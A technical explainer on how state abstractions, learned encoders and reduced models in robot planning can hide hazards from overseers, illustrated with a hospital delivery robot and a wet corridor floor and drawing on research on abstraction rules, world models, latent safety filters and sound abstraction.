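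A model covers the nurse's model if each of the nurse's features is a weighted sum of the model's features, both for what happened and for what the nurse believes happened. For example, the planner may distinguish floors wet from mopping from floors wet from a leak, while the nurse thinks only of exposed loads. The nurse's feature is then the sum of the planner's two. But if the nurse has noticed only mopped floors in the recordings, the ratings don't determine the value of a trip through a leak. The engineer can resolve this by assuming that both kinds of exposure are equally bad, which is true for this nurse.

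A model that leaves out whether the floor is wet fails this test. It assigns the same features to a loaded trip through the corridor on wet and dry days, so no choice of values can make one worse than the other. Covering therefore requires, at a minimum, that an overseer's abstraction distinguish any two runs that the overseer would value differently.

These results assume that a state's value is the sum of its features' values. "Carrying a load" and "wet corridor" are each harmless alone but bad together, and a sum of separate values can't represent that. The model again needs a feature for the combination.

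Lang and Forré suggest taking the features from the activations of a very capable neural network, since other researchers have found that simple linear functions of such activations often match human concepts. The engineers would also need a version of the network that leaves out what the human overlooks. They might get this by prompting the network to think like a typical human evaluator, or by using a copy from earlier in its training. Lang and Forré call this the most speculative part of their proposal and haven't tested it.

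### Listing hazards or keeping every unknown feature

The hospital could list its hazards in advance and keep only the facts needed to recognize them. With one hazard on the list, this gives the 16-state model from the first section, which a nurse can read and a program can check. But if the list leaves out a hazard, overseers can't tell from the model that it is missing.

The hospital could instead keep every feature that nobody has declared harmless. This protects against forgotten hazards as long as the vocabulary can express them, but each added yes-or-no feature doubles the number of abstract states. Adding twenty would turn the 8-state model into one with more than 8 million states. Treating all of these features as locked could also leave the robot with only slow routes, or none.

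A reasonable compromise is to use two models. Software can check each plan against all the unknown features, while the overseer reads a short summary of the known hazards and any unknown features the plan would change. A single delivery may change only one or two. The overseer's answers then shorten the list of unknowns, though an answer may not apply to every trip. For example, a wet floor is probably fine for a load of bottled water but not for bandages.

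Neither model helps with a hazard that the vocabulary cannot express, so the hospital would still need nurses to report spoiled loads.

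## How abstractions chosen for fast planning hide unsafe states

Engineers often choose an abstraction for planning speed before anyone has listed the hazards. Some methods for merging states have exact guarantees, but these cover only the costs and rewards that the engineers specified.

### Rules for merging states

In 2006, Li, Walsh and Littman compared existing methods by what two states must share before a planner may merge them. Most of these merging rules use action values. The optimal value of an action is the total reward the planner can expect if it takes that action now and acts optimally afterwards. For the hospital robot, the reward is minus the travel time, so a higher value means only fewer minutes to the ward.

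The table follows the definitions and theorems in *A Theory of Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*. An abstraction that satisfies one rule also satisfies every rule below it.

| What merged states must share | Is the best plan in the abstract model still optimal? |
|---|---|
| For every action, the reward and the probability of reaching each abstract state | Yes |
| The value of every action under every policy | Yes |
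| The optimal value of every action | Yes |
| The best action and its value | Yes |
| The best action | Not always |

In *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, Walsh, Li and Littman give an example in which an agent's state consists of two coordinates, a color and a counter. The agent can change the color or the counter at any time, but neither helps it reach its goal. The penalty for changing the color varies by color. An abstraction rule that preserves the optimal value of every action therefore keeps the color, while one that preserves only the best action and its value drops it. Both rules keep the two coordinates. The loosest rule keeps only one coordinate, and the resulting plan is suboptimal.

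The loosest rule can make the hospital robot take a slower route. Suppose the loaded robot can drive from the dock to the ward through either the corridor or the store. The corridor is 3 minutes from the dock and 1 minute from the ward, while the store is 2 minutes from the dock and 5 minutes from the ward. The best action in both the corridor and the store is to drive to the ward, so the rule allows the planner to merge them. Both drives from the dock then lead to the same abstract state, and the planner chooses the store because it is a minute closer. The trip takes 7 minutes instead of 4.

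Some methods compare states only under one fixed policy, as *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) explains. If the robot always takes the corridor, such a method can ignore whether the store is crowded. This is fine for predicting the robot's next trip, but an overseer considering sending it through the store needs to know about the crowd.

### An exact abstraction with a hidden hazard

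The 8-state hospital model, which keeps the room and the load, satisfies the strictest rule in the table. The time a drive takes and the abstract state it leads to depend on the rooms and the load, but not on the floor or the battery. A given drive therefore takes the same time and leads to the same abstract state from all six concrete states in a fiber.

The abstract model therefore leads to the same 4-minute corridor route as the full one, and the floor there is wet on one trip in ten. An overseer who works from the abstract model can't see these unsafe trips, although the abstraction doesn't cause them.

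The abstraction also makes unsafe states harder to prevent. A policy for the 8-state model has only one entry for "dock, carrying", so it must give the same action on wet and dry days.

| Policy | Average minutes | Unsafe trips |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the corridor | 4 | 10% |
| Always take the store | 7 | 0% |
| Take the store only on wet days | 4.3 | 0% |

The last policy takes only 18 seconds longer per trip than always taking the corridor, but the 8-state planner cannot use it because the policy needs a model that includes the floor.

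Dropping the battery level from the abstraction, however, is harmless, because even the lowest level is enough for a trip. If the lowest level could leave the robot stranded in the corridor, travel times would depend on the battery level, and the strictest rule would keep it.

The same problem can arise in much simpler settings. Abel's thesis describes a robot in a wide hallway that has to reach the exit at the far end. Its sideways position doesn't affect how far it has to go, so a planner can merge all the positions in each row. If someone has just painted one side of the floor, the merged states don't show whether the robot is driving through the paint.

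*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses an abstraction designed for a shield, a program that blocks a planner's unsafe actions. The abstraction merges states only if they have the same safety label, available actions and possible transition probabilities. When the robot is loaded, the wet and dry corridors have different labels, so they stay separate. The wet and dry dock must then stay separate too, because driving from them leads to states with different labels. The planner can still leave the battery out of the abstraction, but someone has to supply the safety labels.

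### Adding the hazard to the cost

The hospital could also add the hazard to the total time the planner minimizes, for instance with the 10-minute penalty described earlier for driving a load into the wet corridor. The corridor route then counts as 14 minutes on wet days and 4 on dry days, so any rule that preserves the value of every action must keep wet and dry days separate at the dock. With the floor's condition in the model, the planner takes the route through the store on wet days.

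The loosest rule separates wet and dry days at the dock only if the penalty is large enough to change the robot's route. If the penalty were only 2 minutes, the wet corridor would count as 6 minutes and the store as 7, so the robot would take its load through the corridor on both wet and dry days, and the rule would merge them. The strict rules would still keep them separate. Approximate rules can also lose a hazard with a small penalty. Abel lists one that merges states if their optimal action values differ by no more than a chosen tolerance. This limits how much reward the planner can lose, but the model can omit a harm if the hospital set the penalty for it below the tolerance.

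After changing the penalties, the engineers also need to choose the abstraction again. Suppose they keep the 8-state model and average the 10-minute penalty over wet and dry days. The average is 1 minute, so the corridor counts as 5 minutes and the robot still takes it every day. The wet-day penalty would have to exceed 30 minutes to change the route, and then the robot would go through the store even when the floor was dry.

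Even a large penalty in a newly chosen abstraction may not keep the unsafe states visible. Once a loaded robot is in the wet corridor, it has already incurred the penalty. Its best action is to continue to the ward, which takes 1 minute whether the floor is wet or dry. The rule that merges states with the same best action and value can therefore merge the wet corridor with the dry one. The planner still avoids the wet corridor, but if the robot ends up there by mistake, the overseer sees only "corridor, carrying". Applying the penalty when the robot drives on from the wet corridor, rather than when it enters, would prevent this merger without changing the route's total cost, because the remaining cost would be 11 from the wet corridor and 1 from the dry one.

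### Predicates chosen to speed up search

So far, the engineers have started with a list of facts and decided which to drop. A system can also build its vocabulary from scratch. *Predicate Invention for Bilevel Planning* (Silver, Chitnis and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to do this for robots that handle objects. The concrete states in this method include the objects' exact positions.

The planner works at two levels. The upper level searches for an abstract plan, such as "pick up block 2, then stack it on block 3." The lower level tries to fill in the details, such as where to grip the block, and checks each step with an accurate model of the robot's world. If the lower level can't make the plan work, the upper level searches for another one.

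The system starts with 50 to 200 demonstrations and only the predicates needed to state goals. It generates 200 candidate predicates from simple formulas, such as whether a measurement is above a threshold. It then adds the candidate that most reduces the estimated planning time, and repeats this until no candidate reduces it further.

Measuring the real planning time for every set of predicates would take too long. The system therefore estimates it from the number of states the upper level generates in its search, a fixed charge for each attempt to fill in the details, and the probability that each attempt succeeds. If an abstract plan has d more or fewer actions than the demonstration for the same task, the estimated probability is

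(1 − ε) · εᵈ, with ε = 0.00001.

The reasoning is that the demonstrations are close to optimal, so a much shorter plan is probably impossible. For example, with only the predicates for "on another block" and "on the table", the robot plans to stack blocks that it hasn't picked up. The system then adds a predicate that means roughly "holding this block". In the next plans, the robot tries to pick up a block that has another on top of it, so the system adds "nothing above". Finally, it adds "hand empty", because the robot still plans to hold two blocks at once.

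With these predicates, the planner solved 98.4% of new block-stacking tasks within ten seconds, compared with 3.2% when it had only the goal predicates. It solved at least 96.8% of tasks in each of the four test environments. In one of them, it also planned about seven times faster than with predicates the researchers designed by hand.

Predicates that are good for prediction can still be poor for planning. A comparison method chose the predicates that best predicted the next abstract state, and it solved far fewer tasks. In the block-stacking environment, the goal predicates and "holding" were enough for accurate predictions on the demonstrations, so the method left out "hand empty", even though that predicate would have made planning easier.

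The estimate used by Silver and colleagues has no term for safety. It includes a small penalty for complexity, mainly to keep out predicates that neither help nor harm planning. "Floor wet" is such a predicate if the demonstrations take the corridor on both wet and dry days. It doesn't change which plans work or how long the search takes, so the system would leave it out.

Demonstrations by someone who avoids the wet corridor might not help much either. The method counts every action equally, and both routes take two drives. It also estimates whether a plan will work using only the length of each demonstration, so it gives the two routes the same probability. The system might still learn a rule that the corridor requires a dry floor, but it would keep the dry-floor predicate only if this rule reduced search enough.

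The learned rules can also mislead an overseer about what the robot can do. Silver and colleagues require each rule to be correct for at least one concrete state that fits its preconditions, not for all of them, because learned abstractions usually lose important geometric details. The planner can cope because the lower level checks every step, but an overseer who reads only the rules might assume that an action always works when its preconditions are true. The lower level checks that each step leads to the expected abstract state and that the plan reaches the goal, but it doesn't check for hazards, so a loaded trip through the wet corridor passes.

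Later systems have more ways to find candidate predicates. *Bilevel Learning for Bilevel Planning* (2025) trains neural networks as predicates instead of choosing from a fixed list, and *Unifying Deep Predicate Invention with Pre-trained Foundation Models* (2025) uses the knowledge in large pretrained models. These methods might find a predicate for wet floors more easily, but a system that selects predicates only for planning speed could still discard it.

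### Models that ignore unlikely outcomes

A planner can also save time by keeping all the states but ignoring some outcomes of its actions. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2019), in *Minimizing the Negative Side Effects of Planning with Reduced Models*, call this a reduced model. The simplest kind keeps only the most likely outcome of each action and treats it as certain. If something else happens, the robot may reach a state for which it has no planned action and have to stop and plan again.

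Their example is a robot on a sidewalk next to a street. It slides into the street with probability 0.1 at high speed and 0.02 at low speed. In a model with only the most likely outcomes, it never slides. A planner that minimizes time would therefore choose the high speed, even though this makes a slide five times as likely. If the robot does slide, it has to replan while in the street.

Saisubramanian and Zilberstein define the negative side effects of a reduced model M′ as the risky states that the model leaves out:

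NSE(M′) = {s′ : T(s, a, s′) > 0, D(s′) is true, and s′ ∉ θ′(s, a)}.

T(s, a, s′) is the true probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and θ′(s, a) is the set of outcomes that the reduced model keeps. D(s′) is true if a person has marked s′ as an unsafe place to stop and plan. For the sidewalk robot, the marked states are those in which it is in the street.

This definition covers only risky states for which the robot is unprepared. If the reduced model included the slide, the set would be empty. The robot could still slide into the street, but it would have a plan for getting off, and the planner could choose a slower speed if the cost function favored it. An overseer who wants to know how often the robot enters the street needs a different measure.

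Planning with every outcome would avoid these side effects but take too long. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein therefore use a mixed model, called a 0/1 reduced model. It includes all outcomes in states from which the robot is fairly likely to reach a risky state, and only the most likely outcome elsewhere. The model must include the extra outcomes before the risky state so that the planner can prepare for it.

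The system finds out where detail is needed by taking random walks through the problem, solving the small problems these produce, and estimating the probability of reaching a risky state. In the experiments, it used thirty samples and included all outcomes where the probability was at least 0.25.

The experiments covered three domains. The first used data from a university campus to plan when electric cars should charge or return energy to the grid. The second was a simulated racetrack where the car could slip or change speed unexpectedly, and the third was a sailing problem with changing winds. The researchers counted how often each planner reached a risky state without a planned action. The table shows the results averaged over the problems in each domain.

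| Domain | Most likely outcome only | Two outcomes per action | Mixed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car charging | 16.0 | 8.5 | 0 |
| Racetrack | 23.6 | 7.0 | 6.1 |
| Sailing | 38.0 | 20.4 | 4.1 |

The mixed model did best on average in every domain, but the two-outcome model did better on two of the six racetracks. On one of these, the mixed model had 17.0 side effects and the two-outcome model had 11.6.

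The extra detail also led to better plans. On average, the mixed model's plans cost 4% to 8% more than the best possible plans, depending on the domain, while plans from the model with only the most likely outcomes cost 33% to 68% more. The mixed model still cut planning time by about 30% for car charging, 86% for sailing and 97% for the racetrack. Safety and speed therefore conflicted less than one might expect, probably because unexpected states added to a plan's cost as well as its risk.

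These results don't show that the method would find rare physical hazards. In the charging problem, for example, a risky state is one in which the car can't reach the charge its owner wants before leaving. The threshold of 0.25 could also be too high for serious accidents. Suppose the hospital robot had no floor sensor, and its model gave a wet floor a probability of 0.1 as an outcome of driving into the corridor. The mixed model would then keep only the dry corridor. A low enough threshold would also include the wet one, but planning would take longer. It therefore seems sensible to base the threshold on the severity of the harm as well as the available computing time.

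### When the next state depends on the past

A Markov decision process assumes that the current state and action are enough to determine the probability of each next state. This assumption, called the Markov property, can fail in an abstraction because two histories that end in the same abstract state may end in different concrete states.

Suppose the hospital adds a safety warning to the 8-state model by splitting "corridor, carrying" into safe and unsafe halves, as in the first section. On one trip, the robot drives from the dock into the corridor with a load, returns to the dock and drives into the corridor again. The abstract model predicts a 10% chance of an unsafe state each time. But the floor doesn't change during a trip, so the visits are either both safe or both unsafe.

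| Two visits to the corridor | Abstract model | Reality |
|---|---|---|
| Both safe | 81% | 90% |
| One safe, one unsafe | 18% | 0% |
| Both unsafe | 1% | 10% |

The abstract model underestimates the chance of two unsafe visits by a factor of ten. An overseer who has just seen the warning should expect it again on the next visit, but the current abstract state records only "dock, carrying".

Srivastava, Russell and Pinto, in *Metaphysics of Planning Domain Descriptions*, study when this happens in symbolic models. In one of their examples, a robot picks up a block and places it somewhere else. If an abstraction omits whether the block is in the gripper, the "place" action has two possible results. The block moves if the robot has just picked it up, and otherwise stays where it was. The abstract state doesn't show which will happen.

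They call an abstraction Markovian if predicting one abstract action at a time gives the same possible results as carrying out the whole sequence in the concrete model and then abstracting. Written out, this is

[a₁ … aₖ](s) = [a₁] … [aₖ](s)

for every abstract state s and every sequence of actions a₁ to aₖ. The brackets mean the abstract version of whatever is inside them. In the gripper example, picking up the block and then placing it always moves the block. Predicting the two abstract actions separately also allows for the block to stay where it was, so the two sides differ.

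Srivastava and colleagues prove that an abstraction is Markovian if it keeps every fact that appears in an action's preconditions, including the conditions that determine its effects. Concrete states that map to the same abstract state then meet the same conditions, so an action adds and removes the same facts in each. The proof assumes a deterministic model in which the planner can observe the whole state.

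The original 8-state hospital model passes this test because the robot's actions depend only on the room and the load. Although the model is Markovian, it still hides the wet floor. Adding the safety warning breaks the Markov property because the warning depends on whether the floor is wet, which the model omits. The hospital can fix this by adding the floor's condition too, which gives the 16-state model.

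Treating a missing fact as random can also mislead an overseer about what will help. In another example from Srivastava and colleagues, a robot empties a dishwasher using a model that includes the positions of the dishes but not their exact shapes. The robot may try to pick up a plate when a spatula is blocking every way to reach it. If the model gives each attempt a 70% chance of success, it predicts a 91% chance that at least one of two attempts will work. But if the spatula blocked the first attempt, the second will fail too unless the spatula has been moved.

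Sometimes the planner controls the missing detail. A robot that places a block can choose to approach from the left or the right, so an abstract model can leave out the direction and treat the result as the robot's choice. Srivastava and colleagues call this angelic nondeterminism. The hospital robot can't choose whether the floor is wet, so treating the floor this way would make the corridor look safe on every trip. Assuming the worst about every missing detail is more cautious, but the planner may then find no plan that is sure to work.

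Srivastava and colleagues also suggest marking an effect as undetermined. For instance, the rule for placing a block could note that the block might obstruct others, and a separate program could work out the geometry when needed. Similarly, the hospital could leave the floor out of its model and add the note "may expose the load; check the floor" to its rule for driving a load into the corridor. The overseer would then know to check the sensor's report before approving the trip.

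## How learned encoders lose safety information

Training, rather than a person, determines which facts a learned encoder keeps. It adjusts the encoder until the model scores well on some objective, and details that don't affect the score can disappear from the latent. If the hospital robot learned its world model from camera images, the latent could omit the wet floor for two reasons. The floor might look the same on camera wet or dry, in which case no encoder could recover the difference from the image. Or the image might show the puddles and the encoder might discard them.

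If the image lacks the information, the hospital needs another sensor, at least while it trains the model. If the image contains the information but the encoder discards it, the engineers need to change what they train the encoder to do.

### Encoders trained to predict rewards

An encoder has the most freedom to discard details when training asks only about rewards. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that a model of limited size shouldn't spend its capacity on predicting every detail of the next state. They judge a model by the Bellman update, a calculation that planners use to evaluate a policy. For a policy π and a function v that gives every state a number, the update at state s is

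T v(s) = E[ r(s, a) + γ v(s′) ],

where a is the action π chooses, r is the reward, s′ is the next state, γ is a factor below 1 that discounts later rewards, and E is the average over possible outcomes. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and functions if they give the same update for every policy and function in the set.

Suppose the hospital robot's reward is minus its travel time, without discounting. Driving from the dock to the corridor takes 3 minutes and leaves 1 minute to the ward, so the update is −3 − 1 = −4 on both wet and dry days. A model that always predicts a dry corridor and one that always predicts a wet corridor also give −4. Both are therefore value equivalent to the true model for this policy and this function, even though their predictions about the floor are opposite.

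Grimm and colleagues prove that adding policies and functions to the set rules out more models, until only the true one is left. For the robot's 48 states, 48 independent functions are enough if the policies cover every action in every state. A single function that gives the wet corridor a lower number would rule out both wrong models above, but someone would have to know that the wet corridor matters.

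In experiments, models trained for value equivalence led to better policies than models of the same capacity trained to predict transitions, especially when capacity was limited. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) also describes these models' ability to ignore anything unrelated to the task as a benefit. For an overseer, this ability is a benefit only if the task's rewards cover every hazard.

MuZero, a planner that reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi, learns a model of this kind. *What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) explains that MuZero's networks are trained together. The encoder turns the current state into a latent, a second network predicts the next latent and the reward, and a third predicts the value of each latent and the planner's likely choice of action. Training compares the predicted rewards, values and choices with those from real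 play, but never compares a predicted latent with the next state or image.

Jinke He and colleagues trained 80 MuZero agents on a pole-balancing task, a moon-landing task and the video game Breakout. The models predicted total rewards accurately a step or two ahead, but the errors grew over longer sequences, even for the agents' own behavior. The researchers also compared errors across every possible sequence of four or eight actions and found larger errors for sequences that the agent was less likely to choose. Missing observations can't explain these errors, because all three tasks are deterministic and fully observable.

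MuZero copes with its model's errors because its search favors actions it already tends to choose, for which the model is more accurate. When He and colleagues removed this preference and relied on the model alone, planning failed completely in the moon-landing task and Breakout. The model's predictions are therefore probably least reliable when an overseer asks what would happen if the robot took an unusual route.

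The study by He and colleagues measured errors in reward, so it doesn't show which facts the latents keep. It cites *Visualizing MuZero Models* (de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues, 2021), which found that MuZero's predicted transitions can diverge significantly from real ones. Nothing in MuZero's training requires its latents to describe the situation, so an overseer has little reason to expect that they do.

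### Perfect prediction without the unstable directions

LeWorldModel, described earlier, is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA). Its training objective has one term for predicting its own next latent and another that keeps the latents spread out. *Preserving Unstable Modes Through Inverse Dynamics in JEPA World Models* (Toso, LeCun and colleagues, 2026) shows that an encoder can satisfy both terms and still discard the information a controller needs most.

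They study unstable systems, such as a pole balanced on a cart, in which small deviations grow unless a controller corrects them. One of their examples has two directions of deviation, u and s. In suitable coordinates, an action a changes them as follows:

u′ = 1.25u + a

s′ = 0.85s + 0.6a

Without correction, u grows by a quarter at every step, while s shrinks by 15%.

Suppose the encoder keeps only s. The equation for s′ doesn't contain u, so the predictor can calculate the next latent with zero error. If s follows a bell curve in the training data, the encoder can rescale s to match the spread that the second term rewards. The training objective is then at its minimum, but the latent contains no information about u. Toso and colleagues prove that the same construction can discard every unstable direction of a larger linear system.

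The proof shows only that this solution exists, but realistic data can make training more likely to find it. A robot that avoids failure spends most of its time near balance, so the recordings started with typical deviations of only 0.01 in u and 0.3 in s. Without any actions, these become about 0.03 and 0.13 by the end of a five-step recording, so u still looks unimportant. After 20 steps, they would be 0.87 and 0.01. A model with a single number as its latent learned the wrong unstable direction from these recordings, and its controller failed to stabilize the system.

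Toso and colleagues also prove when a controller that sees only latents can stabilize a linear system. They assume that the observations determine the state and that actions can correct every deviation that doesn't die out by itself. Let A be the matrix that gives the next state when there is no action, and F the matrix that turns states into latents. Stabilization is possible exactly when no nonzero direction v satisfies

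Av = λv, Fv = 0 and |λ| ≥ 1.

The encoder must not hide any deviation that persists or grows. If it hides v, two starting states that differ only by v produce the same latents at every step, so the controller takes the same actions in both, even if it remembers earlier latents. The difference between them never shrinks, so the controller can't bring both back to balance. An overseer who reads the latents can't tell the states apart either, because the same latent can come from a system in balance or from one that is about to fall.

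### Reconstructing actions to keep the unstable directions

The remedy is to train another network that looks at the first and last latents of a short recording and works out which actions the robot took in between. For H actions, the added training loss is the average over recordings of

(1/H) Σ ‖âₖ − aₖ‖²,

where aₖ is the true action at step k and âₖ is the network's estimate. If the encoder discarded the effects of the actions, the network could only guess.

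For linear systems with sufficiently varied actions, Toso and colleagues prove that reconstructing the action sequence exactly requires the encoder to keep every direction the actions can reach within H steps. Over a longer recording, the effect of an early action grows along unstable directions and shrinks along stable ones. In the example above, an action of size 1 at the first of five steps changes u by about 2.4 by the end, but changes s by only 0.3. Exact reconstruction is impossible if the action sequence contains more numbers than the latent, so in practice the loss only encourages the encoder to keep the reachable directions.

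The researchers then tested models that learned from images and physical measurements in simulation. The table gives results over ten trials for models trained on one-step predictions.

| Test | Prediction and spread | Prediction and action reconstruction | True simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pole balanced by a linear controller | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Pole balanced by searching over action sequences | 100% | 100% | 100% |
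| Average distance walked by a two-legged robot | 0.06 m | 9.15 m | 14.43 m |

The search-based planner balanced the pole even without action reconstruction, so those latents must have kept enough information for the task. The linear controller needs an accurate model of small deviations near balance, which the standard training did not provide. The experiment therefore shows that training can make information hard to use, a weaker result than the complete loss of information in the proof.

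The remedy can't restore information that a fixed, pretrained image encoder has discarded. It worked with one such encoder, iBOT, but no linear controller succeeded with another, DINOv2. Distortion may explain this failure better than missing information does. Near balance, DINOv2's latents changed 22 to 26 times as much as the physical state, while iBOT's changed by about the same amount as the state.

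The main limitation of action reconstruction for the hospital is that it preserves only information about what the robot's actions can change. It could help an encoder track a load that is starting to tip over. But the robot can't make the floor wet or dry, so the reconstruction loss doesn't train the encoder to record whether the floor is wet.

### Safety filters that cannot see the hazard

A planner can also use its latents to decide when to override an unsafe action. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) describe such a latent safety filter in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*. A classifier, trained on labeled observations, gives each latent z a score ℓ(z) that is negative for a failure. For a deterministic world model, the filter then calculates

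V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max V(z′) },

where the maximum is over the robot's actions and z′ is the predicted next latent. V is the worst score the robot will encounter if it acts as safely as possible from now on. When V gets too low, the filter replaces the planner's action with the one that leads to the highest V. In one demonstration, a filter like this corrected a person who was controlling a robot arm, so that it didn't spill candy from an open bag. Nakamura and colleagues caution that any assurance depends on the training data and on the robot's own representation of the world.

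*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tests what happens when observations don't show the hazard. It distinguishes two problems. In an estimation gap, the observations don't reveal whether the current state is unsafe, as when a wet floor looks dry on camera. In a prediction gap, a failure is visible once it happens, but earlier observations don't show that it is coming.

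To create an estimation gap, the researchers had a robot arm hold a pan of wax over a hot plate. The filter had to lift the pan before the wax went above 72°C. A filter with color and infrared images succeeded in all 20 trials, while one with only color images failed in 17 of 20.

The color filter's main problem was that when it stepped in, it usually left the pan on the hot plate. In one test recording, its world model wrongly predicted that lifting the pan would lead to overheating. On average, the color filter stepped in at a lower temperature than the filter with infrared. The researchers measured temperature by the wax's brightness in the infrared image, which averaged 0.59 when the color filter stepped in and 0.70 when the filter with infrared did. Anything above 0.75 counted as overheated.

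A simulation shows how a filter can learn such a response. A vehicle starts in a hot area, and any overheating becomes visible in color images only after it leaves. The filter that used infrared drove the vehicle out in time. The color filter kept it in the hot area, where it overheated without any sign that an overseer could have seen in the color images.

### How much an observation reveals about safety

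Kim and colleagues measure an estimation gap with mutual information, the amount by which an observation X reduces uncertainty about the safety label Y:

I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X).

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the safety label before seeing the observation, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty left after seeing it. Dividing I by H(Y) gives 0 if the observation provides no information about the label and 1 if it fully determines the label. To estimate this ratio, the researchers trained a linear classifier on the encoder's output and checked how well its probabilities matched the labels of new observations. The result is a lower bound, because a better classifier might extract more information.

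| Observation | Share of maximum information | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wax, color | 0.221 | 0.870 | 0.626 |
| Wax, infrared | 0.801 | 0.969 | 0.983 |
| Wax, both | 0.853 | 0.979 | 0.988 |
| Rice, color | 0.962 | 0.994 | 0.988 |
| Rice, touch | 0.221 | 0.838 | 0.687 |
| Rice, both | 0.968 | 0.995 | 0.988 |

For the wax, color images look nearly as good as infrared when judged by accuracy, because most states are safe. The hospital's floor is dry on nine trips in ten, so a program that always answers "dry" is 90% accurate but provides no information. A perfect sensor would score only 10 percentage points higher. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on safe states and the accuracy on unsafe states, shows the problem more clearly because a program that always gives the same answer scores only 50%.

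The figures for wax are rough because they come from only four test recordings. The measure also can't show whether the encoder discarded a fact or the image never contained it, because the classifier receives only the encoder's output. To check, the hospital could train a separate classifier on the raw images. If that classifier recognized wet floors and the one trained on the latents didn't, the encoder would probably be discarding the information.

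### Spills that the model did not predict

Kim and colleagues used an opaque bottle, either empty or full of rice, to create a prediction gap. A robot arm tilted the bottle, and more than five spilled grains counted as a failure. Color images show a spill clearly, which is why they score 0.962 in the table, but they don't show whether the bottle is full. A touch sensor on the robot's finger provides some evidence of that.

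In 50 trials with a full bottle, the color model gave a spill probability below 0.2 to more than half of the action sequences that caused spills. The model with touch did this only once. Half of the training recordings used an empty bottle, so a model that can't distinguish full bottles from empty ones should arguably have given intermediate probabilities rather than low ones.

The researchers also tested the models' predictions on recordings not used in training. Each model received three time steps of observations, predicted the results of the robot's actions up to 16 steps ahead, and classified those results as safe or unsafe. For the wax, the color model was right 83% of the time, although labeling every outcome safe would have been right 90% of the time. Most of its errors were false alarms, which fits its failure to recognize that lifting the pan was safe.

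The test gave almost no warning for the rice, because the color model was right 98.2% of the time and the model with touch 98.5%. The difference was clear only in the cases where the two models disagreed, of which the color model got 25% right and the model with touch 75%. A team without the touch sensor couldn't have identified these cases.

### The cost of the remedies

For the wax, Kim and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct both color and infrared images from color images alone. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The color images still revealed little about temperature, and the information measure was only 0.15. The model had apparently learned that lifting the pan prevents overheating, but not how hot the wax was. The filter therefore lifted the pan earlier than necessary, at an average brightness of 0.52, and its timing varied much more than when the filter had infrared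 input.

A robot can therefore act safely even though an overseer can't read the hazard from its latent representation. The remedy also requires someone to know in advance that temperature matters and to install an infrared camera for training.

For the rice, the researchers changed the predicted spill probability at which the robot refuses to pour. They ranked 50 recorded spills by the model's predicted probability and set the threshold at the sixth lowest. If future spills resemble the recorded ones, the robot should accept at most about 12% of the action sequences that would cause a spill. The threshold was 0.02 for the color model and 0.24 for the model with touch.

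| Bottle | Robot pours, color only | Robot pours, color and touch |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 14% | 14% |
| Empty | 18% | 60% |

Both robots spilled at close to the intended rate, but the color robot refused 82% of harmless motions with an empty bottle. A stricter target would need more data, because with 50 recorded spills this method can't guarantee a rate below about 2% unless the robot refuses every time.

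### What low prediction error tells an overseer

Low prediction error is evidence that a model reliably predicts the information its latent keeps, in situations and for actions like those tested. It doesn't show that the latent keeps information about the hazard, and choosing the model with the lowest error can even favor an encoder that drops it.

Suppose the hospital robot had no floor sensor and could see the corridor floor only on arrival. One encoder records the floor as 1 if it is wet and 0 if it is dry. At the dock, the best prediction for this number is 0.1, which gives an average squared error of 0.09. An encoder that ignores the floor avoids this error. If the two models are otherwise equally accurate, an engineer who compares only their errors will choose the one that leaves out whether the floor is wet.

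The hospital should therefore test whether the latent reveals each known hazard, and report the results separately for wet and dry days. The tests should include routes that the robot rarely takes. They need labeled recordings made before deployment, because some lost information cannot be detected as missing from the latents alone while the robot is running.

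## Proving that an abstraction preserves safety

Tests can reveal that a planner's model misses wet floors, but they can't rule out every unsafe trip. A proof can, if engineers have a concrete model to base it on. They usually build a conservative abstraction, so that any policy that is safe in the abstract model is also safe in the concrete one.

### Two conditions for soundness

An abstraction is sound for safety if it meets two conditions:

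1. Every concrete step has an abstract counterpart. If the system can move from state s to state s′, the abstract model includes a step from φ(s) to φ(s′).
2. An abstract state counts as unsafe if its fiber contains even one unsafe state.

Bacci and Parker (2020), in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, build both conditions into their abstractions of neural network controllers.

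Suppose a concrete run passes through states s₀, s₁, …, sₙ, where s₀ is a starting state and sₙ is unsafe. The first condition ensures that the abstract model contains the path φ(s₀), φ(s₁), …, φ(sₙ), and the second ensures that φ(sₙ) counts as unsafe. Every unsafe run therefore has a matching abstract path to an unsafe abstract state. If a search finds no such path from any starting state, no unsafe run exists.

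The 8-state hospital model meets the first condition because all its transitions are correct. It fails the second if it marks "corridor, carrying" as safe on the grounds that the floor is usually dry. The hospital can fix this by marking "corridor, carrying" as unsafe, which adds no states. But a planner that uses this model and has to avoid unsafe states must then send every load through the store, so every trip takes 7 minutes.

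The converse of the theorem is false, because a safe policy can look unsafe in a sound abstraction. A robot that takes its load through the corridor on dry days and the store on wet days never makes an unsafe trip. But in the 8-state model, this robot sometimes moves from "dock, carrying" to "corridor, carrying", which counts as unsafe. Researchers call an abstract path like this spurious, because no concrete run follows it to an unsafe state. In the extreme case, an abstraction that put the whole world into one abstract state and marked it unsafe would be sound but would reject every policy.

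### Refinement after a false alarm

Counterexample-guided abstraction refinement (CEGAR) starts with a coarse abstraction and adds detail only in response to false alarms. It often uses a predicate abstraction. In *Neural Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent and Hoffmann define this as an abstraction in which the truth values of a chosen set of predicates determine the abstract state. The 8-state hospital model is an example with five predicates, one for each room and one for the load. Five predicates allow 2⁵ = 32 combinations, but only 8 can occur because the robot is always in exactly one room.

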